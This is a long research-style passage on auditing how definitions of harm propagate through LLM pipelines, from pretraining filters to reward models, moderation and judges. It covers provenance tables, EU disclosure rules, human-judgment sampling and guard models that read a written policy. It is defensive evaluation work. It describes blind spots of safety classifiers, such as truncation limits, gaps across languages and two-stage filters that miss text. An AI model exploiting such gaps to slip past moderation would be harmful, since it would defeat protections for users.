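The auditor first fills in a provenance table with a row for each pipeline stage that applies a definition of harm. The columns record the guideline version, label source, classifier, threshold and action taken on flagged text.

An auditor can begin such a table for Nemotron 3 Nano from public documents. NVIDIA's technical report on the model does not name the classifier that screened its safety data. But NVIDIA's model card describes a guard model that NVIDIA used to exclude harmful content from training. This guard model was built on Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained on Nemotron Content Safety v2. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the model card.

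| Stage | Guideline version | Label source | Classifier | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, stage unspecified | – | Content Safety v2 | Guard model built on Gemma 3 4B | – | Exclude |
| Fine-tuning answers | – | Content Safety v2 and other datasets | Unnamed, perhaps the same guard | – | Remove unsafe answers |
| Reward model | – | The same datasets | Unnamed, perhaps the same guard | – | Pair safe answers with harmful ones |
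| Moderation | – | – | Chosen by whoever deploys the model | – | – |
| Evaluation | – | Content Safety v2 and an internal dataset | – | – | Measure safety |

Given the card, the labels on requests and the checks on answers are much more likely to come from the same annotation. The card also shows that NVIDIA evaluates the model partly on the dataset used to train the filter, so that part of the test cannot reveal a harm that the dataset's guideline omits. The internal dataset on minority sexuality may supply some independent evidence on that subject.

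For moderation, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* describes a guard that can screen both requests and answers. The guard is also built on Gemma 3 4B, but it may not be the model that filtered the training data. An insider could check by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two weight files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and two different files will almost never have the same one.

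Insiders should fill in the table from the files the pipeline loaded, because written descriptions can be out of date or contradict one another, as Cisco's three definitions of harassment did. If a guard model takes its policy from a prompt, the table should also include the exact prompt. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track versions of these prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of older classifiers.

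The auditor should also trace the labels to whoever made the original judgments. Maini and colleagues, for example, filtered pretraining text with a classifier trained on scores from GPT-4o-mini, then fine-tuned their models partly on WildGuard's training data, most of whose labels came from GPT-4. OpenAI's models therefore supplied most of the judgments in both datasets, even though the datasets have different names and makers. The prompts differed, so the definitions may differ, but an auditor should not assume that the two stages are independent.

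A completed table shows where errors could spread, but not whether they did. A gap in the table is not evidence that the developer used separate definitions.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain, covering data from pretraining through alignment and fine-tuning. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

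The template's one field on filtering concerns illegal content. Providers give a "general description" of their measures, such as keyword lists or classifiers, and need not reveal trade secrets. Rude or insulting text is often legal, so a provider could fill in this field correctly without mentioning a toxicity filter. The field also excludes data selection, such as choosing data to make a model more capable. NVIDIA's guideline for its quality classifier, which marked toxic pages as low quality, might fall under that exclusion.

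The summary only partly covers labels. Providers must describe datasets that they paid people to label, but a narrative description is enough. They must also name models that generated synthetic training data, except models they used only to clean or enrich data. That exception would probably include a language model that labels web pages for a filter, so providers would not have to name it.

NVIDIA's summary for another model, Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, mentions "rule-based filtering, and model-based filtering" without naming a classifier. It also describes removing images with "profane or inappropriate" accompanying text. Profanity is usually legal, so NVIDIA disclosed a little more than the template requires, but a reader still cannot tell what counted as inappropriate.

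The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, includes a more detailed documentation form. Most of the form is confidential, and regulators can see the fields below only if the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, requests them.

| Field | Information relevant to an audit | Available to regulators | Available to companies building on the model |
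|---|---|---|---|
| How data was obtained and selected | Methods and resources for annotation | On request | No |
| Data curation | Cleaning and other processing | On request | Yes |
| Unsuitable data sources | Methods for detecting illegal and other unsuitable content | On request | No |
| Identifiable biases | Methods for addressing bias in the data | On request | No |

The recommended length for each of these answers is 200 to 400 words, which leaves little room for a full guideline or a list of thresholds. The AI Office can request more information if its work requires it, so it could in principle obtain a complete provenance table. Signatories are encouraged to consider publishing parts of the form, but don't have to.

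Compliance with the public requirement has improved, at least in the number of summaries published. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, and the developer of one had not labeled it as a summary under the law. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has since listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. OpenAI's summaries mostly earned a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's mostly earned a C and a D+.

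Companies often give vague answers in the field on illegal content. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for stating that it "may use" certain measures, which leaves open whether it used them. In the same field, xAI's summary for its Grok model listed no relevant measures.

Even an excellent grade would not show whether a pipeline's stages share a definition of harm. Blankvoort and colleagues score summaries on 242 points, 17 of which concern data processing. The Swiss model Apertus received full marks for data processing, but the score measures how well a summary answers the template's questions, and the template doesn't require a guideline or threshold.

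Other disclosures have the same limits. California also requires a summary of training data, but the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic contained only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic states that it trains Claude to avoid harm using a constitution, human feedback and prompt classifiers. This gives an auditor three places to look for a shared definition, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers and human raters follow the constitution.

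The report cards that Maini and colleagues propose would give an auditor safety scores and the frequency, per million tokens, of harmful phrases in 14 categories. The phrase counts don't depend on the safety classifier, so they could reveal some of the harmful text it misses. But they include a news report that quotes a threat as well as the threat itself, and they omit any harm for which nobody listed a phrase. An auditor would also want a card for the text that the filter removed, broken down by dialect and subject.

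### Comparing decisions with other classifiers

Next, the auditor rescores a sample from each stage with classifiers built on other guidelines, using the trace to help choose them. GLiGuard, for instance, would be a poor check on WildGuard because it was trained on WildGuard's labels. The comparison classifiers also need categories that the original lacks, or the rescoring will mostly show differences in strictness.

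For a pretraining filter, the sample should include both removed and kept documents. The filter may have wrongly removed documents that the other classifiers pass, and it may have missed harmful content in kept documents that they flag. Developers can sample removed documents only if they stored some of them. Outsiders can recover the documents removed from an open corpus by rerunning its public filter on the original web pages, but they can't recover what a company removed from a private corpus.

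For a reward signal, the auditor compares answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose another classifier flags 20 percent of the answers from before training, and the reward classifier passes a quarter of those, so 5 percent of all the answers are disputed. The table shows two possible results after training.

| Result | Flagged by the other classifier | Flagged by it but rewarded as safe | Disputed share of its flags |
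|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Outcome A | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Outcome B | 12% | 10% | 83% |

In both outcomes, most of the remaining flags are disputed. In outcome A, the disputed answers have become slightly rarer, so training has mainly removed the harm that the reward classifier recognizes. In outcome B, they have doubled, which suggests that training favors them. An auditor who looked only at the last column would confuse a reward that overlooks disputed answers with one that encourages them. Neither outcome proves that the disputed answers are harmful, because the other classifier may be wrong.

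To audit moderation, the auditor needs messages and answers that the filter passed as well as those it blocked. User complaints are useful, but they mostly concern visible errors, such as a blocked message, and a person harmed by an answer may never report it. Only an insider can sample live traffic, and they need rules for handling private conversations.

Outsiders face a further obstacle if a service returns only a label. François and colleagues note that Azure's safety service and GPT-4 did not give developers the probability scores needed to calculate some standard accuracy measures. Without scores, an outsider also can't tell whether changing the threshold would be enough to correct an error.

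### How many answers people need to judge

Classifiers can show where definitions disagree, but people have to judge which disagreements involve harm. For example, an auditor can take all the answers a model writes, before any output filter, and group them by how the reused classifier and several others label them. The auditor then draws a random sample from each group.

| Reused classifier | Other classifiers | Share of output | Answers judged | Judged harmful |
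|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | All pass | 95% | 300 | 0 |
| Passes | At least one flags | 1.5% | 200 | 60 |
| Flags | At least one passes | 2% | 200 | 80 |
| Flags | All flag | 1.5% | 200 | 190 |

Among the answers that the reused classifier passes and another flags, 60 of 200 are harmful, or 30 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. These disputed answers make up 1.5 percent of output, so the harmful ones among them are about 0.45 percent of output, with a range of 0.36 to 0.54 percent.

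Dividing the answers into groups reduces the number that people must judge to make this estimate. The table includes 900 human-judged answers, but a simple random sample of that size would contain only 13 or 14 from the disputed group.

The group that every classifier passes is harder to assess. If 1 percent of its answers were harmful, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none rules out rates much above 1 percent but not rates below it. Under the "rule of three", the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/*n* after *n* samples with no harm.

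One percent of this group is 0.95 percent of all output, twice the harm found among the disputed answers, so this group needs the larger sample. If no harmful answers are found, lowering the upper limit on the group's harm to 0.45 percent of all output would take a sample of about 630 answers, and lowering it to 0.1 percent of the group would take about 3,000.

This uncertainty also affects the classifier's miss rate. Based on the table, known harm makes up about 2.7 percent of output, and the reused classifier misses 0.45 percentage points of that, or 17 percent of known harm. If the output that all classifiers pass contained the most harm consistent with the sample, the miss rate would be 39 percent. Reporting only the lower figure would mean assuming that output is safe whenever all the classifiers pass it.

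That assumption is especially risky for omissions that many taxonomies share. Egal and Taskin found one such omission, the lack of a category for a child's report of abuse. Poor replies to such reports may also be so rare that a random sample of 3,000 contains none, so the auditor has to look for them deliberately.

Mistakes by the human judges matter most in this group as well. If they wrongly call 1 percent of harmless answers harmful, they will find about three "harmful" answers in a sample of 300 that contains none. There are so few apparent misses that rereading each one more carefully takes little time. The auditor should also reread some of the answers judged harmless, because judges can overlook harm.

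### Asking people two different questions

The auditor should ask separately whether an answer breaks the written guideline and whether it is harmful. People trained on the guideline can judge the first question. People from groups that the decision affects should judge the second, without being shown the guideline's categories. Röttger's team calls the first kind of label prescriptive and the second descriptive. Comparing the two identifies what needs correcting.

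| Breaks the guideline | Harmful | Likely fault when the classifier passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The classifier misapplies its guideline |
| No | Yes | The guideline omits this harm |
| Yes | No | The guideline is stricter than these judges, and the classifier does not enforce it |
| No | No | None, so the other classifier's flag is probably wrong |

Suppose that 15 of the 60 harmful answers break the guideline and 45 do not. The developer could try to correct the 15 (0.11 percent of output) with better training on the existing guideline. A perfect classifier trained on the same guideline would still miss the other 45 (0.34 percent). This second figure is the audit's best evidence that the definition is at fault. If the trace shows that other stages use the same guideline, they probably miss this harm too.

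Judges from different groups may judge the same answers differently. If one group finds 60 of the 200 disputed answers harmful and another finds 90, the estimates are 0.45 and 0.68 percent of output. Sampling more answers would make each figure more precise but would not make the groups agree. The auditor should publish both figures, because an average would depend on how many judges came from each group. Balancing the judges by race alone would not balance their attitudes.

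The judges also need the context that changes an answer's meaning, such as the preceding messages and any relevant information about the speaker. If they see more context than the classifier did, they will find some errors that no guideline could have prevented, and the developer would have to give the classifier more context to fix them.

### Functional tests

A functional test consists of short texts written to check one ability. HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, has 29 of these tests. Some check whether a classifier detects threats or slurs, and others check whether it avoids flagging harmless text, such as a reclaimed slur or a sentence that quotes hate in order to condemn it. XSTest tests chatbots for unnecessary refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

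An auditor can run the same test sentences through the pretraining filter, the guard model and the judge. If all three flag reclaimed slurs but handle quoted hate correctly, and a classifier with unrelated labels shows a different pattern, the three may well share a definition.

A rule that suits one stage may not suit another, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what each stage should do with each kind of text.

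New tests can target faults that standard test suites don't cover. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. Anyone could have found this by scoring two versions of a long comment, one with an insult at the beginning and one with the same insult at the end. They also cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Comparing scores for translated pairs can reveal such gaps without access to the model itself.

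Outsiders can test a finished chatbot in a similar way. Egal and Taskin invented five messages, each following a documented pattern in how children disclose abuse. They scored replies from 0, for no acknowledgment, to 3, for a suitable follow-up question. Scoring separately, they agreed on 24 of the 30 replies. All six disagreements concerned one message, in which a child reports that a friend is being abused and asks how to keep it secret.

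All six chatbots recognized the harm in that message, but none did so to the same degree when a child mentioned an injury at home in passing while asking for homework help. This contrast is more informative than the overall score because it shows what kind of message causes the failure. It doesn't show whether the cause is the training data, the reward or the product's instructions.

Functional tests don't measure a classifier's error rate in ordinary use. A classifier that fails half of HateCheck may make few mistakes on a cooking forum, where sentences like those in HateCheck are rare. Passing every test shows only that the classifier handles the cases it was tested on, which its developer may have used for training.

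### Swapping the definition at one stage

To find out which stage causes an error, a developer can train small models that differ only in which stages use a revised definition of harm. Suppose the old definition omits a kind of harm that the revised one covers. The pretraining filter, the reward model and the output filter can each use either definition, which gives eight systems.

This requires only two pretrained models, one for each data filter. The developer trains one copy of each model with each reward, which produces four finished models. Changing the output filter doesn't require retraining them, so the developer can apply both versions of the filter to the same answers.

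People then judge the answers by a standard independent of both guidelines. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that are harmful and reach users.

| Output filter | Reward | Old pretraining filter | Revised pretraining filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Old | Revised | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Revised | Old | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Revised | Revised | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Averaged over the other settings, revising the pretraining filter lowers harm by 0.35 points, revising the reward by 2.05 and revising the output filter by 2.55. But revising the reward lowers harm by 3.5 points on average with the old output filter and by only 0.6 with the revised one, which already catches many of the answers that the revised reward would prevent.

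A developer who revised one stage at a time, leaving the others on the old definition, would measure drops of 0.6, 3.6 and 4.2 points in the share of harmful answers. These add up to 8.4 points, more than the original 6.0 percent of answers that were harmful. Revising all three stages lowers harm by only 5.0 points because their effects overlap. Comparing all eight systems shows this overlap and how much harm would return if someone removed the output filter.

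The two pretraining filters should remove equal amounts of text, or the models might differ because one had less to learn from. The two rewards should also penalize flagged answers equally. The developer should repeat each training run with different random starting points, since two models trained in the same way can still behave differently. With three runs per design, the experiment needs six pretrained and twelve finished models.

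Detecting small effects also requires many human judgments. With 2,000 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference between 6.0 and 5.4 percent is about 1.4 points. The experiment could detect the effects of the reward and output filter, but finding no significant difference for the pretraining filter would not show that it has no effect. Using a classifier to judge more answers would bring back the problem that the audit is meant to detect.

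Maini and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on pretraining data treated in different ways and kept the fine-tuning data almost the same. At three points, they measured the share of attacks that got a harmful response.

| When measured | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% |
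| After further fine-tuning on math problems | 38.8% | 23.0% |

The difference almost disappeared after safety fine-tuning and then returned when the researchers trained the models on harmless math problems. Auditors who tested only the finished chatbot would have concluded that pretraining hardly mattered. Auditors running a swap experiment should therefore also test the models before safety fine-tuning and after the kind of fine-tuning customers are likely to do.

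Maini and colleagues also tested removal by itself. After the math training, a model trained only on text with the safest score had a success rate of 43.8 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for one trained on the raw data. Adding rewritten versions of harmful text lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, and adding refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1 percent. The treatment of flagged text matters, but all these models relied on the same definition of harm, so the experiment did not test the effect of a different definition.

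They also compared tagging harmful text during pretraining with adding tags only during fine-tuning. After the math training, about 8 percent of attacks succeeded against the models with pretraining tags, compared with about 30 percent against the others. However, the models with pretraining tags apparently also learned from the rewritten text and refusals, while the others had standard pretraining, so the tags may account for only part of the gap.

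A swap experiment can show that the definition used at one stage affects small models. A larger model might respond differently, so the developer should run at least part of the experiment at two model sizes. Outsiders with enough computing power can run it on an open corpus with public guard models. Their results would show which effects are possible in such a pipeline, but couldn't confirm that those effects occurred in a company's private one.

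### Repeating the audit after updates

The auditor should keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it after every change to a guideline, classifier, prompt or threshold. Pozzobon's team recommends a similar control set for public rankings.

Comparing the total number of flags before and after a classifier update can miss most of the changed decisions. Suppose that, out of 2,000 texts, the updated classifier flags 30 that it used to pass and passes 10 that it used to flag. The total rises by only 20, or 1 percent of the texts, although 40 decisions changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the classifier has probably become stricter. People still have to read the 40 texts to determine whether that is an improvement.

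Rescoring fixed texts tests the classifier but not the language model, whose answers may change after each update. To test the model, the auditor needs to run the same prompts again and have people judge the new answers. Part of the test set should stay secret so that developers can't tune the system to it. Because slurs and coded language change, the auditor should also add new texts regularly and report their results separately, so that results on the original texts remain comparable across audits.

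Hartmann and colleagues point to the evaluation software of the research group EleutherAI as a model for record-keeping. Whenever contributors change a test in a way that affects its results, they give it a new version number and record the date and a description. An auditor could keep the provenance table the same way, creating a new version whenever any cell changes.

EU rules help with only part of this. Companies that sign the European Commission's code must update their documentation form and keep old versions for ten years after a model's release, so regulators could compare them. The public summary changes only when further training adds data that calls for an update, normally at six-month intervals. A developer who changed a moderation threshold would not have to update the summary, and outsiders would have to find the change by testing the product.

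## Using more than one definition, and what it costs

If an audit shows that several stages miss the same harm because they share a definition, developers can correct that definition or stop relying on a single one. They can write a separate definition for each stage, use classifiers that take a policy as input each time they run, keep annotators' disagreements in the labels, or use a classifier that an outside body maintains. All of these options have drawbacks, and a single definition also has advantages.

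### A separate definition for each stage

A rule that works at one stage may be impossible to apply at another, because the stages have different information. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. A live system can use the rest of the conversation to judge which is more likely. A pretraining filter has only a document that contains the answer, so it can't apply a rule about the user's intent. A rule based on topic alone would remove ordinary chemistry.

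| Stage | Information available | Definition that could suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | One document | A narrow list of dangerous technical knowledge |
| Reward signal | A request and an answer | How much harmful help the answer gives |
| Moderation | A conversation and perhaps the user's age | A detailed policy that depends on context and audience |
| Judge | A test request, an answer and time for review | A standard written separately from the others |

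The evidence for narrow pretraining filters is fairly good. Anthropic's weapons filter caused no significant loss of general knowledge, while broad toxicity filters had wider side effects.

Definitions can also vary by audience. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for services that teenagers use. A developer can use the same classifier with these policies in a product for teenagers and with a different policy in a product for adults.

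Each definition needs its own guideline and tests, and usually its own labels. Developers also have to look for conflicts between definitions, such as a reward that allows frank answers about drugs and an output filter that blocks them. With four definitions, they have six pairs to check. Even then, all four may omit the same harm, just as the 17 taxonomies in Egal and Taskin's audit all omitted children's reports of abuse.

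### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier infers its policy from labeled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a policy and a text as input, reason in writing about how the policy applies to the text, and then give a decision. A developer can change the policy without changing the weights. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own policy on posts about cheating.

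The models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI trained the tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the actual risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total compute.

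To save compute on subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers that are meant to miss very little, and Safety Reasoner reviews only the text they select. The system therefore catches harmful text only if both steps flag it. If the small classifiers select 95 percent of the harmful text and Safety Reasoner recognizes 90 percent of that text, the system catches 85.5 percent. If the developer adds a rule about a subject that the small classifiers don't select, Safety Reasoner will never receive the text that breaks it.

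OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right label for every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores on public test sets.

| Model | Correct on all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
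| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A score of 46.3 percent understates accuracy on individual policies. If the test used ten policies and errors on them were independent, it would correspond to 92.6 percent accuracy on each. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so accuracy on each could be higher or lower than that. The extra training helped much more on this test than on the public sets, where it added about 2.5 points.

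OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer with a stable definition and enough labels may therefore lose accuracy by switching to it. The model is more useful when a harm is new or nobody has labeled enough examples of it.

A new moderation policy applies from the next message, but it does not restore documents that an earlier filter removed or undo what the model learned from earlier rewards.

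Developers could also use a policy-reading model in the earlier stages, but running it on all the pretraining data would take a lot of computation. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, so a classifier as large as the model in training would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining, even if it wrote no reasoning. Developers could instead have the policy-reading model label a sample and train a small classifier on those labels. That would take much less computation, but it would again fix the definition in a set of labels.

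### Tests with changed policies

Several tests from 2026 suggest that giving these models a new policy often doesn't change the definition of harm they apply in practice, even though their main appeal is that it should.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a safety policy and then changed it. One variant classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about the listed subjects as unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, more than 15 percent of the verdicts should have changed, but the models changed only about 5 percent on average. They were about as accurate with no policy as with the original one, so they were probably relying mostly on what they had learned in training.

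Most of the models could apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they were not simply bad at following instructions. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. Under the policy about self-harm and sex, the new wording raised their accuracy on prompts from 57.5 to 68.1 percent (guessing would give 50). But it lowered accuracy from 68.4 to 49.4 percent when the models judged prompts together with answers under the stricter variant.

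The 5 percent is an average across 13 models, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Alloula and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most responsive to a new policy and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found much larger changes. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of four models' verdicts on the actions of AI agents, nearly all in the intended direction. Part of the difference probably comes from the test cases. In the main sample from one benchmark, people had labeled half of the cases differently under strict and lenient standards, compared with about a tenth in the full benchmark. A policy that is more lenient overall may also change models' verdicts more readily than one that reclassifies a familiar category as safe. That can't be the full explanation,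 because one of the variants Alloula and colleagues tried also changed only the strictness.

Rewording alone also flips some verdicts. In this study, it flipped up to 9.1 percent more than rerunning the same prompt did. So a developer who edits a policy can't assume the new rule caused every changed decision.

Long policies are another difficulty. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name exactly which rules a conversation broke. The table shows how often the models got the whole set right.

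| Kind of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Rules in an invented vocabulary | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This is much harder than deciding whether a conversation is safe. Language models wrote the policies, but real policies are also full of exceptions, such as the one for fiction in Cisco's harassment constitution. When gpt-oss-safeguard checks one rule at a time, exceptions lower its score by only about four points. But this takes about 29 runs per conversation instead of one, and someone must first match each rule with its exceptions.

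A more direct test of whether a model uses the policy is to delete the rule that a text breaks, so that the right verdict becomes "safe". Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found that DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36 percent of such cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, switched in 64 percent, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. They conclude that the specialized training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, although the two models also differ in other ways.

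Different training may help. *SingGuard* (2026) labels the same text under several policies, so that a model can't predict the label from the text alone. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictory examples for the same purpose. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies, while a general model with 26 billion scored 88.8. But the benefit may not extend far beyond the training policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data raised the score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same domain but barely raised it on two others.

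### Shared training data in policy-reading models

Two models that read different policies may still have learned from the same labels. Three recent ones overlap considerably.

| Model | Some of its labeled data | Source of the example reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Content Safety v2, also called Aegis 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| LPG | Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, GuardSet-X | Qwen3-32B |
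| GSPR | Aegis, BeaverTails, GuardSet-X, WildGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Both teams tried to keep their models from learning a single definition of harm. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies, and Li, Zhao and Xiao gave their model a different list of rules with every example. But varying the rules doesn't correct the labels. If annotators overlooked a kind of harm in BeaverTails, both models learned to allow it.

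A developer using Nemotron 3 Nano could be misled in this way. Nano learned when to refuse from Content Safety v2, and NVIDIA's policy-reading guard learned from the same dataset. If the developer puts the guard in front of Nano and writes a new policy, only the policy is independent of Nano's training. In the model card, NVIDIA warns that the guard may do worse on very specific custom policies and may miss harm that its training data represents poorly. The developer needs an independent check for those poorly represented harms.

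### Labels that keep disagreement

A developer can record how different people would judge each text instead of choosing one definition of harm. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 70 percent of another consider a post harmful. The share of annotators who call it harmful would be 25 percent if nine in ten came from the first group, and 45 percent if the groups were equal in size. Either way, a majority vote labels the post harmless, and the label doesn't show that most of the second group considers it harmful.

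With a separate figure for each group, the stages can apply different rules to the same labels. The pretraining filter might remove only what most people in both groups consider harmful, so this post would stay in the training data. A forum used mainly by the second group might hide it. If every stage averaged the two groups' figures and used the same cut-off, the developer would again be using one definition.

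Precise figures require many ratings per item. Estimating the second group's 70 percent to within 10 points takes about 80 annotators from that group for a single post. At five ratings per conversation, the ratings collected for the DICES dataset would have covered 7,280 conversations instead of 350.

Models can reduce this cost by learning how a group judges harm across many texts. Goyal's team, for example, trained separate classifiers on labels from different groups. Oesterling and colleagues kept their models of individual annotators readable by using only features present in a text, such as a mention of a weapon. In one version, the model predicts "unsafe" if any rule matches. A reader of these models can tell whether an annotator has a different view of harm or misunderstood the task, which matters because labels that preserve disagreement will otherwise preserve mistakes too.

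A middle tier such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label takes fewer resources, but it records disagreement between models, not people. ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks used in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, has both a strict and a lenient human label for 1,476 records of agents' actions, so a developer can change strictness by switching between the two sets of labels. Neither design shows who disagrees, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the disputed text.

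### Outside governance and ten requirements

A developer could also give part of the work to an outside body. After Jigsaw announced Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues proposed ten requirements for a research tool to replace it.

| Requirement | What the maintainers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every model, dataset and metric a fixed version that others can cite |
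| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report the results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, free of any vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
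| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and annotation scheme to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Audit continuously and publish the findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit can't end the service |

Independence matters most for shared misses, because it would rule out using the same tool to filter a model's training data and to grade the model. Versioning and open annotation schemes would make errors easier to trace. None of the ten would make it cheaper to retrain a model that was already trained on data from a faulty filter.

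Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements, but they point to organizations that already work in a similar way. MLCommons maintains AILuminate as a versioned benchmark, with a working group drawn from industry, universities and civil society. In 2022 it also took over Dynabench, an evaluation platform that Meta had started. Perspective was never handed over to another organization in this way.

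Money is one obstacle, because maintainers have to keep revalidating the tool as language changes, and research grants don't last long enough to pay for that. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate the cost. Privacy is another obstacle, because using context means collecting data about speakers and their targets, and publishing an annotation scheme can reveal information about annotators.

Good governance could also increase reuse. Perspective spread partly because it was convenient, and a better-run successor would be even more attractive. Hartmann and colleagues partly address this risk by calling for several instruments, each measuring one well-defined thing, instead of a general toxicity score.

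### The case for one definition

With one definition, a developer can treat the same text the same way across products, and anyone who wants to challenge a decision has only one document to read. One correction reaches everything built on the definition, as at Cisco. With four definitions, someone has to make the same correction four times and may miss one.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes this approach furthest. Its makers generated about 1.26 million training records from one constitution with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and paired every harmful subcategory with a harmless one on the same topic. An auditor can trace a mistake to a particular subcategory. The paper also notes that datasets collected elsewhere were labeled under their makers' own policies. A developer who pools them may end up using several definitions that nobody chose or wrote down, which is worse than using a single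 definition that everyone can read.

The weakness of this approach appears when the classifier disagrees with an outside test. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of the classifier's apparent misses on public benchmarks to labeling errors in the benchmarks, which may well be right. But if reviewers settle these disputes by consulting the constitution, they will also dismiss harm that the constitution omits.

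One definition also produces fewer wrongful flags than several independent checks that can each block a text. This is a reason to avoid stacking filters, but a developer can give each stage its own definition without stacking them, for example by running one output filter and using a different definition for grading.

The law provides a stronger reason to keep some categories fixed. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most places. A platform can't let each customer write its own policy on them. Hartmann and colleagues observe that the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act all impose duties that presuppose harmful content can be measured. Fixed categories make it possible to check whether a company has met those duties. The legal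 argument is much weaker for rude comments or reclaimed slurs, which are often legal.

Even when the law fixes the definition of a category, platforms can use different classifiers to detect it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, platforms had relied on only a few opaque classifiers to find previously unknown abuse images. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released another, with a model card that covers its definitions, training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Platforms can now compare its decisions with those of the classifier they already use, and judge both by the same legal standard.
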